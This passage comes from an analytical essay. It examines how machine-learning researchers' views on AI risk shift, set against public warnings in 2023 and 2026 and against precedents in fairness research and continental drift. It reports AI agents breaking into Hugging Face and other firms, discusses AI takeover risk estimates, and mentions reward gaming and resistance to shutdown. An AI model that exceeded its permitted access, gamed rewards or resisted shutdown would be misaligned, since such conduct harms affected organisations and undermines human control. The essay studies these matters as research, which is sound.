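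The comparison is rough because it stops before 2024, when the share of safety papers jumped the most, and opinion could follow research after a delay. The surveys also cannot show what researchers would have believed without the programmes. Still, by 2023 the growth in money and staff had not produced a visible rise in how dangerous the wider field thought AI was.

Specialists could still affect the wider field in ways that take longer to appear. They can build the demonstrations that sceptics ask for, answer questions from colleagues who would not read a stranger's email, and explain public failures of AI systems to journalists and officials. A programme that wants this influence should place people in ordinary ML departments and company teams. If most of its graduates join organisations where everyone already agrees with them, the number of specialists will grow, but few other researchers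 will hear the case for concern about AI risk.

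## Public warnings by leading researchers in 2023 and 2026

Shah expected a striking event to alarm influential researchers first, and the rest of the field to follow over 1 to 10 years. In 2023 two of the most famous researchers in machine learning said they had changed their minds about AI risk. In 2026 a serious security incident came shortly before a series of warnings from inside the leading AI companies. Both years provide evidence on whether striking events and prestigious researchers change other researchers' views faster than outreach does.

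### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, one of the highest honours in computer science, for their work on deep learning. All three had signed the 2015 open letter on "robust and beneficial" AI, so they were already familiar with the subject in 2023.

Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer thought so. In other interviews that month, he said he had changed his mind partly because Google's language model PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, which he had expected to take much longer. He had also come to suspect that artificial neural networks learn better than brains do. The largest language models had about a hundredth as many connections as a human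 brain but held far more knowledge than any one person, and many copies of a model could share whatever one of them learned.

By 2015, Hinton already accepted much of the argument for AI risk. He told the *New Yorker* that year that less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones, but he did not expect human-level AI before 2070. By 2023 he thought the danger was much closer. He attributed this change mainly to his own study of the new systems, and little of it to his colleagues.

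In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) recalls that for a long time he "minimized the arguments of some of my colleagues". He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that other people would find a solution in time, as many of Gates's interviewees assumed. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, convinced him that the field was much further along than he had thought. He blames motivated reasoning for his earlier resistance and wonders whether the world would be better off if he had listened.

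New systems made an old argument seem urgent to both men. The same systems did not have that effect on most other researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was still 5% in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. One explanation is that rapid progress alarms people who already half accept the argument for AI risk, but only leads everyone else to expect advanced AI sooner. If so, earlier outreach may have mattered after all. The evidence for this is thin because it is largely two people's memories. Bengio also wrote his account more than three years later, in an appeal to researchers he hoped would change their minds too.

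### The letters of March and May 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. If the laboratories refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,000 experts had signed, including Bengio. Stuart Russell and Elon Musk also signed, and the number of signatories later passed 30,000. Hinton did not sign.

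The letter warned of an "out-of-control race", propaganda and lost jobs, so it is not clear from a signature what the signatory feared. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked early signatories why they had signed. Relatively few saw AI as a looming threat to humanity.

The Center for AI Safety published a much narrower statement on 30 May. It said in one sentence that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people initially signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement was clear about the danger but committed signatories to nothing, so a chief executive could sign it without changing what their company did.

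LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, refused to sign the March letter and said he disagreed with its premise. When the May statement appeared, he replied that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it did not exist. He thought it was too early to discuss how to make such AI safe before anyone had a basic design for a system as intelligent as a dog. In April, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, had joined LeCun in publicly opposing a pause.

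Much of this disagreement was about timing. LeCun thought dangerous AI was far away, as Hinton had until recently, so further progress could in principle change LeCun's mind. Other critics objected to the field's priorities, and more capable AI would not answer that objection. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on an earlier paper about the dangers of language models said the March letter distracted from harm companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers.

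### From the July letter to the Hinton Lectures

In 2026, calls to slow AI development began before OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at least one other company. On 4 June, Anthropic had become the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed that its AI model Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code.

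A week later, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They also thought competition kept any single company or country from slowing down. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

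On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and said he was leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly.

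Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone. Hubinger's personal estimate of the chance was more than 10% within a decade (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). AFP (2026) reported several resignations at major companies in those weeks, accompanied by similar warnings.

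Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace that month, and other executives supported the idea. *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (Associated Press, 2026) says their support intensified the debate over whether the worst scenarios were plausible.

Bengio addressed his October essay to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. He argued that safety teams were not slowing the race enough, because their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He concluded that people who truly put safety first should leave. Bengio conceded that employees have far more information and resources than outsiders, which is a serious reason to stay. If leaders take their view of risk from senior colleagues, as Shah assumed, a successful appeal would also remove some of the people best placed to persuade those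 leaders.

The same month, Hinton, Bengio and more than 400 other scientists signed an open letter in response to the security incidents. According to Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, they wanted an international AI regulator and public disclosure of breaches. Kervin (2026), in *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures*, adds that they wanted companies to block internet access by default for models capable of hacking.

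Christiano, who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November. He began by saying that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He put the risk for the next year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). The organisers intended the series for the public (AI Safety Foundation, 2026, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*), so any effect on ML researchers was probably indirect.

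### How many employees signed

*Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). By 2 August it had 1,324 (Willison, 2026). The organisers had evidently collected most of the names in advance, and the first five days of publicity added only about 17%.

Calculating the exact share of employees who signed would require a list of each company's staff, but a rough upper limit is possible. Epoch AI's projections for 2027, taken back one year at its assumed growth rates, give about 4,400 employees at OpenAI and 4,700 at Anthropic. Even if every signatory had worked at one of those two companies, only about 15% of their combined workforce would have signed. Signatories also came from Google, Meta and smaller firms. If Google and Meta together employed another 9,000 people on AI, the share would be about 7%.

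These percentages understate support among researchers because the totals include sales, legal and other staff. If 4,000 of the employees were researchers and nearly all the signatories came from that group, still only about a third of them would have signed. Nobody has published the figures needed to check this.

Senior researchers were much better represented. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Mark Chen, its chief research officer; and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI. Amodei and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also signed. These names matter more to Shah's argument about who advises decision-makers than the total number of signatories does.

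| Date | Letter | Signatories | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | over 1,000 at first | stop training systems beyond GPT-4 for six months |
| May 2023 | Statement on extinction | over 350 at first | make the risk a global priority |
| Early 2026 | "We Will Not Be Divided" | nearly 1,000 | resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI |
| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" | 1,324 by 2 August | develop the means to slow AI research |
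| October 2026 | Scientists' letter | over 400 | create an international regulator |

TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes signatures on the military AI letter from those two companies alone, so the turnout for *Pacing the Frontier* was not exceptional. Signing it in July was also fairly safe, because employees who signed were mostly agreeing with management. Anthropic had already called for a pause mechanism, and OpenAI issued a supportive statement, which thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

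Agreeing with the wording also does not imply a yes to Shah's third question, since someone can want the means to slow down without thinking that work on superintelligence must wait until the safety problems are solved. Some signatories clearly do think it must wait, but the total number of signatures does not show how many.

### Which events were warning shots

The break-in at Hugging Face is the clearest warning shot in this record. Safety researchers had long predicted that capable systems would act outside the limits their operators set, and the break-in was a public example that fell well short of catastrophe. Later disclosures made it harder to dismiss as one company's mistake. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) also mentions intrusions by agents that Anthropic and Meta operated.

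Even so, experts disagreed about what the incidents meant. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that security experts thought the incidents called for tighter oversight, not panic. The demands in the October letter are compatible with both that view and the fear that nobody will be able to contain future systems.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 were warning shots only in the looser sense that they showed AI was more capable than many researchers had thought, which made human-level AI easier to believe in. Neither release was a failure of control. The letters, resignations, appeals and lectures were reactions to events and contained little new evidence about how AI systems behave. Coxon's thread is a partial exception because it reported what senior colleagues said in private, though outsiders cannot check its account.

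It is hard to say how much the break-in contributed to the July letter. OpenAI disclosed it only seven days earlier, the letter does not mention it, and collecting more than 1,100 names across rival companies probably took longer than a week. In comments published with the letter, signatories mostly wrote about the speed of progress. Matthew Rahtz, who had worked on capability evaluations for three years, called the recent pace "a shock". Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, wrote that progress kept surprising her however often she revised her predictions. Like Hinton in 2023, both seem to have been reacting more to the pace of progress than to the break-in.

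The break-in's effect on the October letter is much clearer, since the signatories were responding to the incidents. Coxon also thought the break-in had made agreements between American companies to slow down "more viable". That would be important even if nobody's estimate of the danger changed, because people who were already worried might now expect their rivals to cooperate.

### New concern or new candour?

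Many of the people who spoke out in 2026 had been worried for years. Amodei, Olah and John Schulman, who wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with three others, were among the first 20 names displayed with the July statement. Hubinger's job is alignment research. Christiano was already concerned in April 2023, when he published an estimate of 22% for an eventual AI takeover, but his 2026 lectures were more urgent and gave a much shorter timescale.

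Hubinger's estimate was also less unusual than the reaction to it suggested. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes a similar figure, at least 10%, from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. On each of the extinction questions in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, more than two-fifths of respondents had given 10% or more, though without Hubinger's ten-year limit. Hubinger's statement was new because a senior employee made it publicly while discussing his employer's lack of a plan.

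Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers speak moderately to the press but express fear in private. If he was right, some of the warnings that followed came from people who were already worried. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), published two days after the resignation, collected warnings from nine experts and described how Coxon had prompted other employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI to speak up. Most people could not have studied the question and changed their minds in two days, but people who were already worried could have decided that speaking had become safer.

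Schulman gave a related reason for signing the July statement, which he thought would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Researchers who know that their colleagues are worried may be more willing to refuse a project or support a rule. Speaking openly about their worries could start the cascade that some of Shah's commenters imagined. But it could also be that only the researchers who were already worried speak up, and no one else's opinion changes.

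There is little evidence about other researchers. Sandle reported a survey in which a majority favored slowing or stopping AI development, which suggests that concern spread, if the sample was representative. Hendrix found that in five national polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. A bare majority among researchers would therefore make them no more cautious than the public, and would not show that expert warnings had influenced them more than the news had.

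In July 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* predicted that a survey of American and Chinese experts would produce contradictory answers and no clear majority. It also predicted that beliefs would converge as the risks became more apparent, and suggested that dialogue would speed this up. This view is close to Shah's but gives dialogue a larger role.

So far the record supports the first half of Shah's forecast better than the second. Influential people did react within months in both 2023 and 2026, although the main trigger in 2023 was impressive technology rather than an accident. The wider field's estimate of the danger had not risen by October 2023, five months after the statement on extinction. This is strong evidence that warnings from prestigious people do not have a rapid effect, but Shah allowed up to ten years. His forecast therefore could not fail on this point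 until 2033 if the ten years began in 2023, or until 2036 if they began with the break-in.

### Researchers who became more hopeful

Bengio is now greatly alarmed but increasingly optimistic. He told AFP in September that "we're losing control". In an October essay, he wrote that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, but that he had "never been more confident" of a path to AI that stays under human control. His optimism rests on work at LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million.

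LawZero is developing what Bengio calls Scientist AI, a system designed to make honest predictions rather than pursue its own goals. In Rob Wiblin's interview *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, Bengio argues that developers could turn such a predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the approach would be as sound in practice, and think it may arrive too late to matter because leading systems are advancing quickly and are expensive to match. Bengio was recruiting for LawZero when he said this, but he had little reason to feign confidence, since he could have made more money elsewhere.

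Hinton also sounded more hopeful for a time. In August 2025 he suggested that developers might give AI something like a maternal instinct, because a baby's influence over its mother is a rare case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. Shivaune Field (2026) writes in *'Sock puppets'* that by the Hinton Lectures he was emphasising that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control.

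Some of the concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate had also lowered their estimates in 2023, mainly because politicians and the public were paying more attention. Like Bengio, they saw a better chance of avoiding the danger but still accepted the argument that it was real.

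## How fairness became a subject of machine learning research

Fairness research studies whether computer systems treat some groups of people worse than others without good reason, for example by wrongly rejecting more loan applications from women than from men. It is the closest precedent for AI risk because machine learning researchers took up a new concern about harm within about a decade. In 2020, Shah cited it as evidence that such concerns can spread quickly.

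### From a workshop to a conference rule

*15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) dates the first research to about 2009 and describes a slow start. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil left a job in 2011 to study questions of fairness, and wrote in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models*, a 2014 post on the blog mathbabe, that as far as O'Neil knew, nobody else was thinking about them at the time.

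On 12 December 2014, Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas held the workshop *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* at NeurIPS in Montreal. Their description on the NeurIPS website cites a White House report from earlier that year, which warned that automated decisions could discriminate even if nobody intended it and called for more technical expertise to prevent this. Hardt and Barocas presented the subject partly as a set of problems that might have "novel computational solutions".

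In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published "Machine Bias", an investigation of COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts used to judge how likely defendants were to commit another crime. Reporters compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with what they did over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, replied that the score was fair because a high rating meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

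Both claims could be true at once. By the end of October, Alexandra Chouldechova had proved, as had Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan in a separate paper, that an imperfect score cannot meet both standards of fairness in full if the groups reoffend at different rates. For a score that simply labels people high or low risk, Chouldechova's result follows from an identity:

FPR = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

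Here *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, and PPV is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend. FNR is the share of reoffenders whom the score misses, and FPR is the share of non-reoffenders whom it labels high risk. Suppose PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.4 for two groups, so the label is equally reliable for both. If half of one group reoffends, its FPR is 40%. If 40% of the other group reoffends, its FPR is about 27%. No adjustment to the score can remove that gap without making the label less reliable for one group or missing more of its reoffenders.

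The subject got its own conference on 23 and 24 February 2018, when the Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency, now called FAccT, first met at New York University. Its proceedings include "Gender Shades", in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial systems from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The highest error rate among the three systems was 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test the following year and found that new versions from all three companies made far fewer errors on darker-skinned women.

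In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering possible harms as well as benefits. The rule came six years after the first workshop and four years after ProPublica's investigation.

### Why researchers took it up

Researchers who doubted that bias was a real problem could check, because courts and companies were already using the systems in question and ProPublica had published its data, which became a standard test set for new methods. *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024), a study of computer scientists who work on fairness, describes how they used a biased dataset to convince colleagues, and themselves, that fairness was a relevant research problem.

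The problem also suited the way ML researchers work. Once someone had defined fairness as a number, others could prove theorems about it, design algorithms to improve it and compare their results. Researchers then packaged the measures into software toolkits, so newcomers could begin without studying law or sociology.

Outside pressure gave companies a reason to care about fairness too. Journalists were looking for biased systems, and American law already banned discrimination in lending, hiring and housing, whether or not a computer made the decision. A company could also respond without giving up its product, as the makers of the face classifiers did.

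These advantages also narrowed the subject. The same study warns that measures of fairness can encourage people to believe that only what the measures capture counts as fair or unfair. One early contributor complained that once a topic becomes fashionable, many people "aim to publish rather than to do something useful".

### Money and company teams

Nobody appears to have added up what fairness research has cost. FAccT paid for its first conference with grants and unrestricted gifts from outside organisations. In 2019 the National Science Foundation and Amazon announced a joint programme of up to $20 million over three years for research on fairness in AI, nearly three times the total of the first AI safety grants in 2015. Universities and companies also paid many researchers' salaries, so the full cost is much larger than these figures.

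Several large companies set up teams to study the harms of their own products, and some later cut or disbanded them. Gebru co-led one at Google until December 2020. She left after managers objected to the paper on the dangers of language models that she had written with Emily Bender and others. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Two months later Google dismissed her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell. Twitter cut most of its team in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company. Microsoft closed its ethics and society team in early 2023, though it kept a separate office for responsible AI, and Meta broke up its Responsible AI team later that year.

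The number of academic papers on fairness kept growing through these cuts. But Shah's argument depends on who advises the people running AI companies, and the gains fairness researchers had made in that role were easy to reverse. Microsoft and Meta made their cuts while hurrying to release generative AI, when advice about harm would have been most useful.

### Paper counts up to 2026

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts six conferences' papers on "responsible AI", a category that covers privacy, fairness, explainability and safety. The total rose from 329 in 2019 to 1,521 in 2025. Fairness and bias accounted for 462 of the 2025 papers, up 13% from the year before, and security and safety accounted for 641, up 23%.

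These totals have grown about as fast as ML itself. At the four general conferences in the count, responsible AI topics together made up about 8% of papers in 2025, a share that Stanford HAI describes as flat since 2019. If fairness makes up the same proportion of responsible AI work there as it does across all the conferences counted, it accounts for 2% to 3% of papers. That estimate is probably too high, because the full count includes two conferences devoted to the social effects of AI.

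| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI papers at six conferences (Stanford HAI) | 329 (2019) | 1,521 (2025) |
| Their share at the general conferences (Stanford HAI) | about 8% (2019) | about 8% (2025) |
| Submissions to FAccT | 725 (2024) | 985 (2026) |

The dedicated conference is still growing quickly. FAccT (2025) reported 812 submissions, 12% more than in 2024, and FAccT (2026) reported 985, 21% more than in 2025. Of the 325 papers accepted in 2026, 115 were mainly about evaluation and only 32 were mainly about developing and deploying systems. The organizers want a wide range of disciplines, so this mix of papers is partly a success, but it also means much of the discussion takes place away from the conferences where researchers present new models.

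A separate count shows slower growth. *Whose fairness?* (2026) sorted 692 papers on AI bias by year and found 53 from 2021, 145 from 2023, 154 from 2024 and 156 from 2025. The big increase between 2021 and 2023 came as large language models spread, and output has barely risen since.

### What ordinary papers say about harm

A count of specialist papers cannot show whether other researchers think about harm. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues looked for evidence in 100 of the most cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 for *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021). They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence and recorded every quality its authors treated as desirable.

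Performance came up in 96% of the papers and novelty in 77%, while none mentioned justice or autonomy. About 68% did not mention any social need the work might serve. One paper discussed possible negative effects, another only mentioned them, and the remaining 98% did neither.

Part of the sample dates from before fairness was an active field, which makes the result look worse. But half the papers came from 2018 or 2019, and even if both papers that mentioned possible harm were among them, that would be only 4% of the later group. Highly cited papers also tend to introduce general methods, whose harms are harder to foresee than those of a finished product. A researcher might worry about harm and still leave it out of a short technical paper, so the study measures what researchers thought a paper needed rather than what they believed.

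Birhane and colleagues also found that the share of these papers with an author who worked for a company rose from 24% in the earlier years to 55% in the later years. This is one reason the loss of company ethics teams may have affected research as well as products.

### What the impact statements contained

The 2020 NeurIPS rule was a better test because authors could no longer leave the subject out. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. About 10% effectively opted out, usually by stating that the question did not apply. The rate was 25% for theory papers, which NeurIPS had allowed authors to exempt, and 1% for papers on the social aspects of ML.

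Most of the others were brief; the median statement had 138 words. Words for positive effects were more common than words for negative ones. Ashurst and colleagues also cite a survey in which the vast majority of authors spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half spent less than one. The most common social concerns were privacy, bias, robustness and safety. "Safety" appeared 202 times in the statements, but in 2020 the word could easily refer to the safety of self-driving cars.

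Authors in adversarial machine learning, a field close to AI safety, did no better. *Adversarial for Good?* (2021) reviewed 88 statements from papers in the field. Only 13 mentioned effects on society beyond security, and five discussed whether the research itself was ethical.

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 had by far the longest statement, at 4,337 words, which discussed misuse, bias and energy use in detail. The statement is a good example of what the rule could achieve, but it also shows that researchers can examine a technology's harms carefully and then build more powerful versions of it.

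The rule did have some force. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that the conference's chairs sent ethics advisers 13 papers that had strong technical reviews but raised ethical concerns. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that their authors revise the statement or remove a problematic dataset. For almost everyone else, a weak statement had no consequences. Official guidance was also limited, as *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) points out, so some poor statements may reflect confusion more than indifference.

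### Checklists and ethics flags

After one year, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that includes a question about harm. The conference rejects any paper without a checklist, but answering "no" or "not applicable" is generally not grounds for rejection, according to the rules reproduced in *FormCoach* (2025), a paper on exercise coaching. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) argues that such checklists teach researchers to see ethics as bureaucracy.

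There is some evidence that authors respond to specific questions. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) examined NeurIPS papers that used crowdsourced workers. In 2020, 12% of these papers disclosed the workers' pay. After the 2021 checklist asked directly about payment, many more did, but other disclosures did not increase significantly.

The current question on harm is broader. Under the version in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), authors should consider harm from a system that works correctly, a system that gives wrong results, and misuse. Its examples include disinformation, surveillance, unfair decisions, and threats to privacy and security. An author could answer the question conscientiously without considering whether people might lose control of AI.

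Natural language processing has a similar checklist. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analysed the answers for 3,214 papers at EMNLP 2025, a leading conference in the subfield. In the main track, 53% of authors did not report discussing any potential risks of their work. When authors answered "no" to a question on the checklist, 44.9% of their explanations were empty or had ten words or fewer. These answers show little sign of reflection, although a short explanation can be a good one.

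The most direct evidence on behaviour comes from ICLR, where reviewers can flag a paper for ethics review. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, found 107 flagged papers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026. Submissions also grew several times over in that period, so the share of papers flagged rose much less than tenfold. The team then traced 446 flagged papers that had been rejected or withdrawn, and compared each with its later public version.

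| What the authors changed | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

Nishi and colleagues also read 25 full review histories and noticed that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after the paper was rejected. In most of these cases only one reviewer had raised the ethical concern. The 83% who did not change their methods include some whose work was already sound and some who thought the reviewer had misunderstood. The study would also miss anyone who abandoned a project because of a flag. Even so, the process was meant to redirect research, and it mostly either changed how authors described their work or had no effect.

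### Was Shah right about fairness?

Shah was right about the speed, at least of recognition. In six years, fairness went from a workshop topic to a question that every author at a leading conference had to answer. That is well within the ten years Shah allowed, counting from either the White House report or ProPublica.

Fairness became a permanent specialty within machine learning and a routine part of submitting a paper, while most research went on as before. Evidence from ML researchers' papers suggests that most of them did not come to see unfairness as a problem they had to solve before continuing their work, though there seems to be no survey on this question.

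Hardt and Barocas held their workshop 17 months before ProPublica published its investigation, so there were already researchers who could turn the public argument into a mathematical one within months. This supports the idea that early field building can help a field respond to a striking event, even if it changes few minds beforehand.

### What carries over to AI risk

Fairness research probably benefited most from being able to measure the harm directly, an advantage that AI risk lacks. Anyone with ProPublica's data could confirm that COMPAS made different errors for different groups, and those errors were themselves the harm. There is no comparable data on human extinction. Researchers can measure behaviour that might lead to it, such as reward gaming or resistance to being switched off, and incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face bring the danger closer to something they can observe.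 But a sceptic can accept all of those measurements and still doubt that they point to catastrophe.

The demands also differ in how much people must give up to meet them. Microsoft and IBM could reduce the errors in their face classifiers and keep selling them. Someone who agrees that nobody should build superintelligent AI until the safety problems are solved may eventually have to support delaying a product, or an entire line of research. The history of fairness research provides little evidence that researchers or companies would make a sacrifice that large, and Gebru's departure from Google is a discouraging example.

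In some ways, AI risk should be easier for researchers to take seriously than bias was. Bias mostly harmed people outside the field, while a catastrophe would kill researchers and their families along with everyone else. Senior figures at the leading companies have also publicly called the danger serious, which gives the concern a prestige that fairness seldom had inside those companies.

Silva and Oduro found that AI safety has already overtaken ethics, a category that includes fairness, in number of published papers. If AI risk follows the same path as fairness, the next step would be a formal requirement. The NeurIPS rule came four years after ProPublica's investigation, and four years after the Hugging Face break-in would be 2030. By then, every author might have to write a paragraph about loss of control, although the experience of 2020 suggests that most would spend less than two hours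 on it.

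## How Earth scientists came to accept continental drift and global warming

Fairness researchers could measure the harm directly, but Earth scientists at first could not do the same for continental drift or global warming. Continents move a few centimetres a year, too slowly for anyone to notice, and climate scientists predicted global warming before they could detect it. Most geologists rejected continental drift for about forty years and then accepted it within about five. Climate scientists reached agreement more gradually, and no single observation settled the question.

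### Why geologists rejected Wegener

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and since drifted apart. The coastlines on either side of the Atlantic fit together, and similar fossils and rock formations appear on continents that are now far apart. Drift could also explain why some regions once had very different climates.

Geologists had good reason to want a new theory. Many had thought that the Earth shrank and wrinkled as it cooled, and that some former continents had sunk to become ocean floor. As the historian Naomi Oreskes explains in *Continental Drift*, several discoveries had undermined this account by the early twentieth century. Field mapping showed that mountain belts had been squeezed more than cooling could explain. Measurements of gravity implied that continents float on denser material, so they could not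 simply sink. Physicists had also found that radioactive rocks produce heat, which cast doubt on the assumption that the Earth was steadily cooling.

Even so, the reaction to Wegener was mostly hostile. Most of the American geologist Frank Taylor's colleagues had ignored a similar theory he published in 1910. Wegener's was too thorough to ignore, and according to NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)*, many of the attacks targeted Wegener personally, as an outsider to geology.

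Geologists debated several possible mechanisms for continental drift in the 1920s and early 1930s. Oreskes therefore thinks it is false that they rejected Wegener's theory because nobody could say what force would move a continent. That explanation is common, and the physicist James Trefil describes a mechanism as "conspicuously missing" from the theory. The British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed that radioactive heat drives slow currents in the mantle, the layer beneath the crust, and that these carry the continents along like a conveyor belt. Geologists now accept this idea in outline. Many geologists read Holmes's papers at the time and thought he had found the cause, but American opposition hardly softened, so the lack of a mechanism was probably not the main obstacle.

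Oreskes attributes the hostility to commitments American geologists already had. They admired modest theories that stayed close to observation, and they thought Wegener had started with a conclusion and gone looking for support. Their model of how the crust floats made very accurate predictions across the United States, and drift seemed to contradict it. Finally, they reconstructed the past by assuming it worked like the present, so they took the remains of tropical animals as evidence of a tropical climate. That inference became unreliable if the arrangement of land and sea could change the climate.

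NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* adds that few North American geologists did research on the Southern Hemisphere, so drift addressed questions they were not studying. Xavier Le Pichon (2019), in *The “revolution” of Plate Tectonics*, suggests a deeper reason: people have always thought of the Earth as permanent and stable. That may be true, but it does not explain why Europeans were less hostile to drift than Americans.

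In 1933 two American geologists, Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis, offered another explanation for the fossils. They proposed that narrow strips of land, like the isthmus of Panama, had once joined the continents and later sunk. The only evidence for these strips was the fossils they were supposed to explain, but the idea was popular in North America and largely ended the debate there. When the South African geologist Alexander du Toit published a much fuller case for drift in 1937, it made little impression on Americans.

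American geologists distrusted Wegener's theory for reasons similar to those of the sceptical forecasters in the debate on AI risk, and they rejected a theory that was broadly right. But the same standards presumably also protected them from many ambitious theories that were wrong and are now mostly forgotten. The history of drift is a reason not to treat a field's rejection of an argument as proof against it, but it doesn't show that rejected arguments are usually correct.

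### Evidence from the sea floor

Studies of magnetism in rocks revived the case for continental drift in the 1950s. As lava cools, its iron minerals record the direction of the Earth's magnetic field. British teams led by Patrick Blackett and Keith Runcorn found old rocks whose magnetism did not point to the present poles, so either the poles or the continents had moved. Rocks of the same age on different continents pointed to different places, which would not have happened if only the poles had moved.

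Runcorn changed his mind about continental drift after comparing the magnetism of rocks from Europe and North America, but few geologists followed. *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* gives two historians' explanations. Ursula Marvin thought most geologists knew too little about rock magnetism to appreciate the result. Homer Le Grand thought disagreement among the specialists encouraged everyone else to wait and see. Both explanations could apply to machine learning, which also has separate subfields and has eminent people on either side of the debate about AI risk.

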